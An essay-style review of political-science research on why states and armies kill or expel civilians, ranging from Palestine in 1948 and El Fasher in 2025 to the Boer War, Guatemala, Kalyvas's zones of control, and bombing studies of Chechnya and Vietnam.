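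Historians still disagree about how much of this anyone planned. The traditional Israeli account is that the Palestinians left voluntarily, and the Arab account is that they were victims of a planned expulsion. The Israeli historian Benny Morris used newly opened archives for *The Birth of the Palestinian Refugee Problem Revisited* (2004), and he accepts neither account of how some 700,000 people became refugees. He attributes the exodus to a mixture of attacks, fear, the collapse of Arab society and expulsions by commanders. He finds no master plan, but he finds that Zionist leaders had discussed "transfer" of the Arab population for years, which he thinks made expulsion easier to accept once the war had begun.

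Walid Khalidi and Ilan Pappé go further and read Plan D as a blueprint for expulsion. They can point to its text, the hundreds of villages Israel destroyed and the ban on return. Efraim Karsh denies that there was any policy of expulsion and puts most of the blame on Arab leaders. In support of his view, Haifa's Jewish mayor begged the city's Arabs to stay, and no general order to expel the Arab population has come to light. In Nazareth, which Israeli troops captured in July, Israel allowed the Arab inhabitants to remain.

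The theory does not require a master plan. It requires leaders who saw the Arabs as a threat to the new state and preferred to have fewer of them in it, and Morris and Pappé mostly agree on this point. If Karsh is right, Palestine is a much weaker example, though the decision to keep the refugees out would still fit the theory.

Large-scale expulsion began in April 1948, straight after the worst weeks of the war for the Jewish side, so desperation could also explain its timing. Desperation explains the later expulsions much less well. By July Israel had the upper hand, and in the autumn, when it was clearly winning, its troops expelled more people in the north and south. Judgements about threats also seem to have influenced whom they expelled. Israeli forces mostly left alone the villages of the Druze, a religious minority whose leaders had come to terms with them.

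### Ethnic cleansing and resettlement across many cases

Ethnic cleansing means forcing an ethnic group out of an area. It often involves killing, but its main aim is removal. Demographic engineering is a broader term that also covers moving in people the state prefers.

Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman (2024), in *"Right-Peopling" the State*, mapped ethnic groups and ethnic cleansing in Europe from 1886 onwards. Minorities were most at risk of ethnic cleansing if their ethnic group dominated another state or if they had once been independent, especially during wars between states. Governments had reason to fear that such minorities would break away with their territory. Ethnic cleansing did almost as much as border changes to make European states more homogeneous.

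This fits the idea that states remove people they see as a threat to their control of land. But the majority may also remember a group backed by a powerful state as an oppressor, so revenge could produce the same pattern.

Bulutgil (2015), in *Social cleavages, wartime experience, and ethnic cleansing in Europe*, used data on Europe from 1900 to 2000 to compare explanations based on states' strategic aims in war with explanations based on war's psychological effects. The psychological explanations did better. If this is right, Downes is right about the circumstances but partly wrong about the reason. Czechoslovakia's expulsion of about three million Germans shows how hard the two motives are to separate. It came after Germany's defeat, when Germany was in no position to threaten anyone. But Czech leaders remembered that Hitler had used this minority as his pretext for dismembering the country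 in 1938, and their fear of a repeat was mixed with a desire for revenge.

Bulutgil also found that ethnic cleansing was much less likely in countries with strong non-ethnic divisions, measured by land inequality, political competition and support for left-wing parties. A workers' party that recruits from several ethnic groups would lose members if one of those groups disappeared. This suggests that leaders who want to annex land do not decide alone, and that allies inside the majority can protect a minority.

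The best-designed test of the security motive uses the border between China and the Soviet Union. The two countries split in 1959, for reasons that had little to do with who lived where along the border, and reconciled in the early 1980s. Two political scientists studied how each government changed the population of its frontier in response to the split. They compared the change in China's four provinces on the Soviet border with the change in the other 25, a method called difference-in-differences. If both sets of provinces had been changing in parallel before 1959, any extra change in the border provinces is probably an effect of the split.

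The Sino-Soviet split brought at least 300,000 extra people to the border provinces. The most detailed results come from Xinjiang, in China's far west, where the number of ethnic Russians in its counties fell by an estimated 47 percent. No other minority in the study declined in the same way. When some 75,000 Kazakhs and Uyghurs fled to the Soviet Union in 1962, the Chinese government sealed the border to keep the rest in. It seems to have specifically feared people with ties to those in power in Moscow.

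The share of Han Chinese, the country's majority group, rose by about 7 percent across Xinjiang, but by about 14 percent in the counties next to the open northern stretch of border. Mountains protect the southern stretch, and the state put less effort into changing the population there. Counties where the exact border was in dispute saw no more resettlement than others, so China was more worried about infiltration and revolt than about where the line was drawn. The Soviet Union moved Russians into its own side of the border, and the number of Chinese there fell by about a third.

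Hardly anyone died in these removals. Both governments already controlled the territory and could use dismissals, loss of legal rights and deportation. The security motive therefore does not lead to mass killing by itself. It becomes far more dangerous in war, when an army is in a hurry and the people it wants to remove are armed or have armed protectors. Also, few Russians and Chinese left, with the number in the thousands on the Chinese side, and both states controlled internal migration to a degree that few others have.

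### El Fasher in 2025

El Fasher was the Sudanese army's last stronghold in Darfur, in western Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had conquered most of the rest of the region. Most of the city's people belonged to non-Arab groups, especially the Zaghawa, while the RSF and its allied militias are mainly Arab. The RSF besieged the city for about 18 months and captured it on 26 and 27 October 2025. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days. The New Arab's *War crimes committed in Sudan's El-Fasher* reported that at least 4,400 people died inside the city and over 1,600 on the roads out of it.

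Much of what survivors told the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) closely fits the annexation mechanism. Survivors described threats to "clean" the city, and RSF fighters said that Darfur, which means "house of the Fur", now belonged to the Arabs and would become the "house of Arabs". The fighters also treated civilians as part of the enemy's forces, and the Joint Forces that helped defend the city did have close ties to Zaghawa leaders.

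In Jabal Wana, on one of the escape routes, fighters told people that if the RSF's side had killed them in 2003, during the earlier war in Darfur, they would not have come back to fight in 2023. This remark comes close to stating the theory, since the fighters feared future rebellion, even from small children.

The killing also came at the moment of victory. The army had received orders to withdraw on 24 October, and the remaining defence collapsed within days. Visitors later described El Fasher as a ghost town. By one estimate, about 100,000 of its 260,000 inhabitants had fled.

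Other facts do not fit an aim of driving people out, since an attacker with that aim should leave a road open. Months before the assault, the RSF surrounded the city with more than 31 kilometres of earth walls and trenches. During the assault, its fighters shot people at the walls and chased others across open fields with vehicles. The RSF may have closed the roads because a siege requires it, and to stop soldiers from slipping away among the refugees. But the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan also documents the killing of women, children and hospital patients, and concludes that the only reasonable inference is an intent to destroy the Zaghawa and the Fur, at least in part. The medical charity MSF says its own observations are consistent with the mission's findings. No court has yet ruled on the question. The RSF's leader admitted "some violations" and promised investigations, but the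 RSF did not answer the mission's questions.

Greed and revenge also played a part. Fighters held captives for ransom and demanded the most for Zaghawa. One perpetrator told a group of captives that the Joint Forces had killed his people and that he would now kill all of them, which is the kind of wartime experience Bulutgil has in mind.

This is also a civil war, and the RSF, which claims to be fighting for the whole of Sudan, has not formally annexed anything. Darfur became more important to it as a base after its enemies retook the capital, Khartoum, in the spring of 2025. That makes it more plausible that the RSF wanted to secure the region for good, but it also means that the massacre followed a setback. The mechanism explains who died and when better than it explains why the roads were closed.

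### Annexation without mass removal

States have often annexed land and let most of the inhabitants stay. In 1871 Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, with about 1.5 million inhabitants. Those who wanted to remain French could move to France, but most stayed. The majority spoke German dialects, and the German government regarded them as Germans who would come to accept its rule. When France recovered the region in 1918, it sorted the inhabitants by ancestry and pushed out more than 100,000 Germans, many of whom had settled there since 1871. It did not want to remove the Alsatians, whom it regarded as French.

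The war in Palestine offers a similar contrast. Jordan annexed the West Bank in 1950 and gave citizenship to the Palestinians there, including the refugees. Its rulers could imagine them as Jordanians. But no Jews remained in places Arab forces had captured in 1948, such as the Jewish Quarter of Jerusalem's Old City. Neither annexing state removed everybody, and each removed mainly the group whose loyalty it thought it could not win.

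Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 caused very few deaths. Nearly 60 percent of Crimea's population was ethnic Russian, and the Ukrainian troops there hardly resisted, so the Russian army had little to fear behind its lines. In 2022, the Kherson region had far fewer ethnic Russians, and the Ukrainian army was still fighting to retake it.

A state can also avoid the choice by taking less territory. After defeating Mexico in 1848, the United States could have demanded much more of the country, but it took only the thinly settled north. Several senators argued against annexing millions of Mexicans who would have to become citizens. Counting Texas, Mexico lost about half its territory but little more than one percent of its citizens. Taking less land did not protect the Native peoples of the ceded territory, whom neither government had fully controlled. American settlers and soldiers killed or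 expelled many of them in the following decades.

These cases suggest that the intention to annex, which Downes uses to predict victimization, is too broad a predictor. An annexing state becomes dangerous to the inhabitants when it believes they will never accept its rule and that somebody else will help them resist it.

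## Killing civilians to defeat guerrillas

An army may also attack people on land that its own government already rules and does not want to empty, if those people are feeding its enemies. *Draining the Sea* explains much of the mass killing in wars since 1945 in this way. The title refers to Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in. An army that cannot catch the guerrillas may try to drain the sea by attacking the people who support them.

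### Fighters who depend on civilians

Guerrillas avoid open battle, so an army with tanks and aircraft gets few chances to use them. Soldiers may enter a valley, find only farmers, and lose a truck to a mine on the way out. The fighters may be among the farmers or a day's walk away. They depend on nearby villages for food, shelter, recruits and warnings, and the army can find those villages more easily than it can find the fighters.

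Benjamin Valentino, who co-wrote *Draining the Sea*, calls guerrillas' network of civilian supporters "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal" (quoted in Chenoweth 2012, *Political Violence Thought of the Week*). Some governments have therefore found it easier to attack the villages than the guerrillas.

Chenoweth was writing about Syria, where government aircraft were levelling rebel-held villages. Such attacks can kill some fighters, punish the people who helped them, frighten others out of helping, and drive the undecided into government-controlled areas. Desperation can evidently add to these motives. Chenoweth predicted more such killing the longer the war lasted and the more desperate the government became, and in the following years the government besieged and bombed rebel districts of Aleppo and the suburbs of Damascus.

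The strategy requires that the guerrillas depend on nearby civilians. If they get their food and weapons from across a border, burning villages will not cut off their supplies. The army must also be able to reach the villagers, and the government must expect to gain more from weakening the guerrillas than it loses in taxes, labour and goodwill. Unlike a blockade meant to force a surrender, the strategy can work even if the guerrillas' leaders do not care about the victims, because hunger weakens their fighters directly.

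### Burned crops, resettlement and camps

An army can cut guerrillas off from civilians by destroying food as well as by massacre. MacDonald cites French officials in Morocco in 1911, who decided they had to burn their enemies' crops "without mercy", and Portuguese officials in Guinea-Bissau in the 1960s, who endorsed dropping napalm on villages to starve the insurgents.

Armies can also isolate guerrillas by moving civilians out of the countryside. In Malaya after 1948, the British forced nearly 500,000 people into new settlements whose food supply they could control. Relatively few of those people died, but resettlement can be as lethal as massacre. Plakoudas (2015), in *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency*, describes how Italy deported more than half of the nomads of Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, to camps between 1928 and 1932. Guards shot people who fell behind on the march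 across the desert, and disease and hunger killed 40 percent of the internees within three years.

The death toll depends largely on whether the army feeds the people it has moved and keeps their water clean, which makes intent hard to judge. A government can say it only wanted to separate civilians from guerrillas. That may be why it built a camp, but it is a much less convincing explanation for keeping the camp open after thousands have died there.

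### The test on 147 wars

*Draining the Sea* tested the idea by asking which of the 147 interstate, civil and colonial wars between 1945 and 2000 involved mass killing. (In a related chapter, Huth and Valentino specify that the victims can belong to any kind of group, so the definition does not assume an ethnic motive.)

The study found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had a high level of active support from the local population or posed a serious military threat to the government.

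The second comparison is more informative. The theory predicts that killing will increase with civilian support for the guerrillas, because the army gains most from attacking civilians where they contribute most to the guerrillas' strength. If guerrilla wars were bloodier only because they are long and take place in poor countries, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern.

But civilian support for guerrillas is difficult to measure. Farmers do not tell strangers which side they are on, and historians often have to infer it from how the war went. Massacres can also create support, since villagers whose homes the army has burned may join the guerrillas for protection or revenge. Some of the association between support and killing could therefore exist because the killing increased support. The threat guerrillas pose to the government is less open to this objection, but it can also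 grow after a massacre.

The cut-off at 50,000 deaths also puts an army that killed 20,000 people in a small country in the same category as one that killed nobody. A small population may therefore seem to have escaped mass killing only because it had too few people to reach the threshold.

It also matters which wars researchers compare with guerrilla wars. Many interstate wars last only weeks and take place far from large towns, which helps explain why fewer of them involve mass killing. Conventional civil wars, in which two armies fight along a front, are a stricter test. Krcmaric (2018), in *Varieties of civil war and mass killing*, questions the claim that civilians are in more danger in guerrilla wars than in these. The Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939 gives some support to this doubt. It was largely conventional, yet Franco's side executed around 100,000 people or more, most of them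 behind its own lines. An army that captures towns can kill the enemy's supporters there even if there are no guerrillas nearby.

The period may also be unusual. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter*, point out that the superpowers armed both governments and rebels during the Cold War, which allowed weak rebel groups to fight as guerrillas against much stronger governments. After the Cold War this aid stopped, and conventional civil wars between more evenly matched forces replaced many guerrilla wars. The 147 wars therefore include an unusually large number of guerrilla wars, the kind the theory is about. This does not make the mechanism wrong, but the number of such killings in those decades is a poor guide to how many to expect in other periods.

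The theory also does not explain all mass killing. According to Chenoweth, Valentino holds that most mass killings of the 20th century took place in wars against guerrillas. This is a claim about the number of episodes, not deaths, and some of the deadliest episodes had little to do with guerrillas. Stalin and Mao, for example, caused the deaths of millions of peasants who were not supporting any armed group.

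### Guerrilla wars without mass killing

Most guerrilla wars do not reach the threshold for mass killing. Only 12 percent of the colonial wars in MacDonald's data did, even though those wars were unusually brutal.

Many insurgencies are too weak to give a government reason for mass killing. Police and patrols can contain a few hundred fighters in remote hills, while killing tens of thousands of people would bring foreign condemnation and ruin a region that pays taxes. According to Kalyvas (2016), who discusses Valentino's argument critically, Valentino uses the level of threat to explain why some campaigns against guerrillas become extremely violent and others do not.

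The level of threat to the whole country can't by itself explain why armies often massacre people in one district and leave the next alone. A strong insurgency may have loyal supporters in some valleys and none in others. A government may also have alternatives to massacre, such as offering an amnesty, redistributing land, arming villagers who dislike the guerrillas or, if it has good information, arresting the few people who run their supply network. Chenoweth notes that in Valentino's account brutal violence is especially likely where a government sees few other ways to separate the rebels from the population.

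Violence on this scale does not seem to require public enthusiasm. Kalyvas describes it as the work of very small groups, with most people uninvolved and often unaware of it. If so, the decision to use it depends mainly on what leaders believe about the war, and two governments facing similar insurgencies may choose differently.

### The Second Anglo-Boer War, 1899 to 1902

The Boers, white settlers of mainly Dutch descent, had two republics in southern Africa, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. When war with Britain began in October 1899, they fought in the open and besieged British towns. By June 1900 the British had captured both capitals and expected the war to end, but the remaining Boers split into mounted bands called commandos, which cut railway lines and attacked supply columns. Britain soon had more than 200,000 troops chasing perhaps a tenth as many guerrillas.

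The commandos lived off Boer farms, where they found food, fresh horses and news of British movements. At first the British burned farms near the scene of an attack as punishment. From late 1900, under Lord Kitchener, they cleared whole districts, including farms whose owners had done nothing. They destroyed about 30,000 farmhouses, burned the crops, and killed or drove off the livestock.

This left tens of thousands of women and children without food or shelter, and the army moved them into camps along the railway lines. By late 1901 the camps held more than 110,000 Boers. Separate camps held a similar number of Black Africans, many of whom had worked on the farms. Measles, typhoid and pneumonia spread quickly among hungry people in crowded tents. About 28,000 Boers died, roughly four-fifths of them children. At least 14,000 Black Africans also died, and probably more, because officials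 kept poor records of their deaths.

There is no good evidence that British leaders wanted the children to die. MacDonald notes that one purpose of the camps was to save homeless families from starvation. But the army had made them homeless, and for several months it gave smaller rations to families whose men were still fighting, which put pressure on the men. After the activist Emily Hobhouse described the camps to the British public in 1901, the government sent a commission of women to inspect them and then put civilian officials in charge. The death rate fell sharply within months, which shows that many of the deaths were avoidable.

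The war is outside the period that *Draining the Sea* covers, and the recorded deaths fall somewhat short of 50,000, but the mechanism is still clear. The British did not attack farms systematically in the first months, when they faced a conventional army, and started to do so once the enemy depended on farms. MacDonald reports that they also did not target Boer civilians when they fought the Transvaal Boers in 1880 and 1881, in a short war without a long guerrilla phase. The same two peoples fought both wars, so hostility between them cannot explain the difference on its own.

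### When the strategy works

In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes (2007) asks when indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas. He uses the Boer War as a counterexample to the common view among scholars of insurgency that violence against civilians has to be selective, because a population attacked indiscriminately will turn to the rebels.

Plakoudas lists four conditions from Downes's work, and Downes warns that the strategy can wipe out an insurgency only when all four hold. The population must be small, so that the army can kill, move or guard most of it. The region must be small enough to search and close off. The guerrillas must have no outside allies who can replace what the villages gave them. Finally, the local people must be firmly committed to the guerrillas. A possible reason is that an army has little goodwill to lose among people who already support its enemy,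 whereas attacks on a divided population create new enemies.

The Boer War meets two of these conditions well. The Boers of the republics numbered only a few hundred thousand, and no ally could supply them because British colonies and the British navy cut them off from most of the world. But the two republics were about twice the size of Great Britain, so the British had to restrict the area in which the Boers could move, using about 8,000 small forts, called blockhouses, and thousands of miles of barbed wire. The Boers were also less united than the fourth condition suggests, and by the end of the war more than 5,000 were serving on the British side.

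In May 1902 the Boers' delegates voted to accept British terms. Their resolution listed the devastation of the country and the deaths in the camps among its reasons, along with the arming of Black Africans against them and the lack of any reasonable hope of victory. The terms were also generous, with money to rebuild farms and a promise of eventual self-government. The resolution is unusually direct evidence that violence against civilians contributed to the surrender, but nobody can tell whether the British could have won about as quickly without it.

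The camps also created a problem for the British strategy, because the commandos no longer had to feed and protect the families the army took in. At the end of 1901 Kitchener ordered his columns to stop bringing in women and children. They were left on the ruined land, where they became a burden on the fighters. The order reduced crowding in the camps but exposed the families outside to hunger.

Plakoudas regards Sri Lanka's defeat of the Tamil Tigers in 2009 as support for Downes. The Tigers drew on a minority in part of an island, had strong support there, and could not easily get help from overseas. But by then they were holding territory and fighting largely as a conventional army, which weakens the case. Sri Lanka's army had also grown and improved its tactics, so killing civilians may have added little to the victory.

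Most of the conditions were missing in Afghanistan in the 1980s. Soviet forces bombed villages and destroyed irrigation systems, and the war killed hundreds of thousands of civilians and drove millions abroad. But the country was large, and the rebels had bases in Pakistan and weapons from the United States. The Soviet Union withdrew in 1989 without defeating them. This fits Downes's argument, but finding out how often the strategy works would require a list of all the governments that tried it, not just a few well-known cases.

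### Guatemala in the early 1980s

By 1981 left-wing guerrillas were gaining ground in Guatemala's western highlands, where most people are Maya. The army, which dominated the government, responded by destroying whole communities. Soldiers killed the inhabitants, burned houses and maize, and hunted survivors in the mountains. The campaign continued after General Efraín Ríos Montt took power in a coup in March 1982. His press secretary told journalists that the guerrillas had won over many Indians, that Indians were therefore subversives, and that the army had to kill them.

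Guatemala's truth commission reported in 1999 that government forces and their allies committed 626 massacres during the 36-year war, most of them between 1981 and 1983. It estimated that the war as a whole killed more than 200,000 people. Of the victims it could identify, 83 percent were Maya.

The army combined killing with offers of safety. Survivors who came down from the mountains could get amnesty and food, and many had to live in guarded "model villages". The army also forced hundreds of thousands of men into civil patrols, which watched their neighbours and sometimes took part in massacres. Plakoudas notes that many villagers went over to the government to escape reprisals. The guerrillas lost much of their support and never again threatened to take power, although the war lasted until 1996.

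Much of this closely matches *Draining the Sea*. The guerrillas had strong local support, and the worst killing was in the areas where the army thought that support was greatest. How much of a threat they posed is less certain. The commission concluded that the guerrillas never had the military strength to put the state in imminent danger, and that the state deliberately exaggerated the threat. Researchers will therefore get different results depending on whether they record a government's fears or its enemy's strength.

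The commission also found that the army had committed acts of genocide against Maya groups in four regions, so racism may have been a separate cause. But the army was evidently willing to kill civilians even without an ethnic divide. Between 1966 and 1968, it killed several thousand people while fighting a few hundred guerrillas in eastern Guatemala, where most peasants were not Maya. It killed far more people in the highlands, and the guerrillas' greater support there and the army's contempt for the Maya could both explain why.

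### What colonial wars add

MacDonald's data on colonial wars allow a broader test of whether guerrilla tactics or attitudes to the enemy matter more. About three-quarters of states in these wars victimized civilians, most often with the methods armies use against guerrillas. Colonial forces burned villages in 72 percent of cases, destroyed food in 45 percent and forced people to resettle in 31 percent.

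His coding somewhat exaggerates the contrast with interstate wars. He counts the systematic burning of villages and widespread destruction of crops as victimization, though some such campaigns kill few people directly. On a four-point scale of brutality towards civilians, colonial powers in the 20th century averaged 3.5 and states in interstate wars 3.0.

MacDonald explains the violence with three features of colonial war. The strategic feature is that colonial armies often fought guerrillas, and so had the incentives that *Draining the Sea* describes. The normative feature is that officials often regarded their opponents as racially inferior, which made it easier to punish whole communities and to claim that the laws of war did not apply. The institutional feature is that colonial governments were weak and relied on settlers or local allies, who had their own reasons for violence and whom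 the governments could not or would not control.

He tested these explanations with a regression that held other factors constant, such as the length of the war and the type of government. The table shows how much each condition raised the predicted probability of victimization. It also shows his results converted to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

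| Condition | Rise in predicted probability | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent used guerrilla tactics | 18 percentage points | 8 |
| Opponent had a different racial identity | 46 percentage points | 7 |
| Settler colony, compared with direct rule | 61 percentage points | 19 |
| Indirect rule through local allies, compared with direct rule | 34 percentage points | 5 |

Race and guerrilla tactics had nearly the same effect on the odds of victimization, although the effect of race looks much larger in percentage points. The prediction for guerrilla tactics starts from a typical colonial war, which crossed racial lines. Victimization was already likely in such a war, so its probability had less room to rise. The result for race is also less stable, because it depends on whether the analysis includes war aims and the presence of settlers.

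MacDonald's best evidence for the guerrilla mechanism is a comparison of two wars fought by the British East India Company, which governed much of India. In the 1840s the Sikhs fought the company mainly in open battles. British officers praised their courage, and the company did not systematically burn villages or crops. In 1855 the Santal people of Bengal fought as guerrillas, and the company destroyed their villages. Both opponents were Indian, so a simple divide between white and non-white cannot explain the difference. The comparison also shows that tactics changed how the British judged their enemies. The governor-general wrote that the Santals had "ceased to deserve mercy", which is a moral condemnation and not only a calculation about supplies.

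To show the effect of race, MacDonald compares the Boer War with the Zulu rebellion of 1906. In the Boer War, the British army put three officers on trial for murdering Boer prisoners and civilians, and officials tried to improve the camps after protests. In 1906, colonial forces drove starving African women and children back into the bush, and in two supposed battles killed every African man they found. The Black camps of the Boer War also support his argument, because reformers paid them much less attention even though many of the people in them came from the same farms as the Boers.

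Settlers and local allies are a larger problem for the theory that governments choose to kill civilians as a strategy. Settler militias could gain land and livestock from a war, and during the Matabele War of 1893, in what is now Zimbabwe, raiding parties took an estimated 100,000 cattle. In northern Nigeria in 1906, British officials stood by while local troops massacred the people of Satiru, a town that had rebelled. A government may tolerate such forces as a strategy, because they are useful against guerrillas, but the forces themselves often decide whom to kill, and for their own reasons.

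MacDonald's data also cast doubt on earlier counts. *Draining the Sea* identified two mass killings in colonial wars after 1945, in Indochina and Algeria, while he counts eight. In a sample of 84 cases, Downes had found that only 29 percent of colonial powers targeted civilians. MacDonald attributes the differences partly to newer historical research, which has uncovered abuses in wars that scholars used to consider restrained. Since 84 percent of colonial wars after 1917 were guerrilla wars, most of the additional mass killings probably occurred in guerrilla wars too, so they do not necessarily weaken the guerrilla thesis.

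The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the 20th century. In MacDonald's analysis, guerrilla tactics raised the probability of civilian victimization by 12 percentage points in the 19th century but by only five in the 20th. He suggests that armies may have learned to fight guerrillas without targeting civilians, but he doubts this because many campaigns after 1945 were so brutal. He also suggests that guerrilla war may have become so common that it no longer distinguished one colonial war from another. If nearly every opponent used guerrilla tactics, there would be few other wars to compare, and the effect of those tactics would be hard to estimate.

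## Information about the population and the choice of victims

Some armies that fight guerrillas arrest or kill only the people who feed the fighters and carry their messages, instead of burning whole villages. To do that, they have to know who those people are. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2006) uses this need for information to explain where each side kills and whom.

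It is hard to find out who in a population is an enemy. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy. Guerrillas also have trouble telling friends from enemies, because any villager may be an informer. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action. In the Philippines, communist rebels killed hundreds of their own members and supporters in the late 1980s because they feared informers.

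### Selective and indiscriminate violence

Violence is selective if the killer chooses each victim because of what that person is suspected of doing, and indiscriminate if the killer chooses a group or a place. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) count an attack on any group as indiscriminate, however small the group. So an army that carefully identifies the one hostile village in a valley and shells it is using indiscriminate violence.

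Selective violence can still kill innocent people. If soldiers shoot a man because his neighbour falsely accused him to get his field, the killing is selective. The difference between selective and indiscriminate violence matters because of what everyone else learns from it. Villagers who believe that soldiers shoot only the enemy's helpers can protect themselves by not helping the enemy, but that doesn't protect them from shelling.

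### Why people inform

Kalyvas thinks that most people in a guerrilla war help whoever controls the place where they live, because they want to survive. Many other writers on guerrilla war assume that people help the side they prefer. Kalyvas cites an account of a Vietnamese rice farmer who could attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next day. The local communists reported that 90 percent of the villagers supported the revolution, and the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted.

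Control also affects whether people inform. An informer risks revenge because the victim's family can denounce him to the other side, and secrets are hard to keep in a village. In one Greek village that Kalyvas studied, a hooded informer came with German soldiers to point out members of the resistance, but so many villagers recognized him that he had to take the hood off.

His model turns this into a simple calculation. Let *x* be what a villager gains from a rival's death, *y* the cost of dying himself, and *q* the probability that the rival's family gets him killed in return. He denounces the rival if

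*x* > *q* × *y*

As an illustration, Kalyvas sets *x* to 33 and *y* to 100. The villager then informs only if *q*, the chance of retaliation, is below about one in three. The more firmly his own side controls the village, the better it can protect him and the lower *q* is.

An armed group also has to decide whether to act on the accusations it hears. Where the enemy is completely absent, hardly anyone can be helping them, so most accusations are probably false and killing people over them would only make enemies. Combining the two decisions gives a prediction for each of five zones of control.

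| Zone | Who controls it | Who informs | Predicted violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, fully | Government supporters, but mostly falsely | No selective violence; any killing is probably indiscriminate and by rebels |
| 2 | Government, mostly | Government supporters | Selective killing by the government |
| 3 | Both sides equally | Almost nobody | Little or no selective violence |
| 4 | Rebels, mostly | Rebel supporters | Selective killing by rebels |
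| 5 | Rebels, fully | Rebel supporters, but mostly falsely | No selective violence; any killing is probably indiscriminate and by the government |

Surprisingly, Kalyvas predicts little or no selective violence in zone 3, where the two sides have equal control. Both sides have many secret helpers there, and each has strong reason to root out the other's, but neither can protect its informers. Villagers therefore keep quiet for fear of retaliation, which Kalyvas compares to mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers.

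He tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where a communist-led resistance fought the German occupiers and their Greek allies during the Second World War. Using interviews and court archives, he worked out who had controlled each village at different times and who had killed whom. The results broadly supported the theory. Selective killings were concentrated where one side was dominant but lacked full control, and rare where the two sides were evenly matched.

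The theory also failed in some villages, such as those where neighbours protected one another and nobody informed, although informing would have been safe. Much of the evidence about who was in control came from people's memories half a century later, and people who remember a killing may remember the killers as having been in charge even if they were not.

### When innocence brings no safety

*Killing Civilians in Civil War* (Brandsch 2020) reports that most studies find indiscriminate violence harms the side that uses it, while a smaller number find that it works.

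The main argument that indiscriminate killing backfires is that it makes staying out of the war more dangerous. Suppose that an army kills 20 percent of the rebels in a district and 1 percent of everyone else. A young man who joins the rebels adds 19 percentage points to his risk of death. If the army starts bombing villages and kills 15 percent of the people in them, joining adds only five points. Joining may even make him safer, since fighters have weapons and hiding places and civilians are easier to find. The bombing also gives him a reason to seek revenge.

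People who favour the rebels' cause will benefit from a rebel victory whether or not they fight, so most would rather let others take the risk. Indiscriminate violence helps the rebels recruit because it makes staying at home risky too. Plakoudas notes that Soviet partisans provoked German reprisals, for example by torturing captured soldiers, to push reluctant villagers into the resistance.

In an earlier article, *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas considers incomplete data, ignorance, cost and institutional constraints as possible reasons why armies kill indiscriminately. He gives most weight to cost, because selective violence takes far more resources. To kill selectively, an army has to station men in villages, recruit informers and check what they say, while a battery of guns can shell the same villages from thirty kilometres away.

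### Russian shells in Chechnya

Testing whether indiscriminate violence backfires is difficult because armies usually attack places where the rebels are already strong. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied attacks that had little to do with the rebels' strength, from Russia's second war in Chechnya, which began in 1999. Russian forces at the Shali base fired at random times to make it dangerous for rebels to move around, and drunken soldiers did much of the shelling from Khankala, the main Russian base.

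Lyall recorded 159 artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. He paired each place with a similar one that the Russians had not shelled in the same period, matching them on such things as population, poverty, altitude and earlier rebel attacks. He then compared the change in rebel attacks over the following 90 days.

The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled places and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The drop in the shelled places was larger by 0.51 attacks, or 24 percent of their original level. Attacks declined after strikes that killed people, whereas most scholars would have expected more attacks in revenge. Nor did attacks increase in neighbouring villages, as they should have if the rebels had just moved there.

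Lyall suggests that shelling can disrupt rebels' supplies and turn villagers against fighters who draw fire on their villages but cannot protect them. He did not observe conversations between villagers and rebels, so this explanation is less certain than the result.

A post on Duck of Minerva questions whether this kind of fire was random. If gunners avoided villages where they expected trouble, or favoured villages that were already quietening down, some of the apparent effect would come from their choice of villages, not from the shelling. The matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because nobody outside the Russian army knows everything its gunners knew.

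Even if the estimate is right, the shelling saved few soldiers compared with the number of people it killed. Lyall calculates that it prevented about 81 attacks and saved about 71 soldiers and allied militiamen. The same strikes killed at least 265 people.

### American bombs in Vietnam

Studies of Vietnam suggest the opposite. Kocher and colleagues examined more than 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam in the second half of 1969. American advisers regularly answered questionnaires about each hamlet, which produced ratings on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The researchers combined these ratings with records of where American aircraft had dropped bombs.

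Of the hamlets the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. Bombed hamlets in the other categories were also more likely to move towards the Viet Cong.

The Americans bombed fully communist hamlets about ten times as often as fully government-held ones, so bombing may have been a sign that the government was about to lose a hamlet rather than a cause of the loss. Kocher and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching similar hamlets and by using an instrument, meaning something that influences the bombing but affects the outcome only through the bombing. Their instrument was Viet Cong control in July and August. This is a weak point in the study, because past control of a hamlet can easily affect later control without any bombs.

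Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, make this criticism and use a better instrument. An American computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then printed it rounded to a whole number. Air force planners used the rounded score when they chose targets. Hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were practically the same, but the planners saw a 2 and a 3. Hamlets just below the cut-off were significantly more likely to be bombed.

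Comparing hamlets on either side of the cut-offs therefore comes close to a random experiment. An increase from no bombing to the average level raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, and 38 percent of the sample had one. Attacks by the Viet Cong became nine points more likely. The local government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and access to primary school fell by 16 points. In a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to the planners, the cut-offs made no difference.

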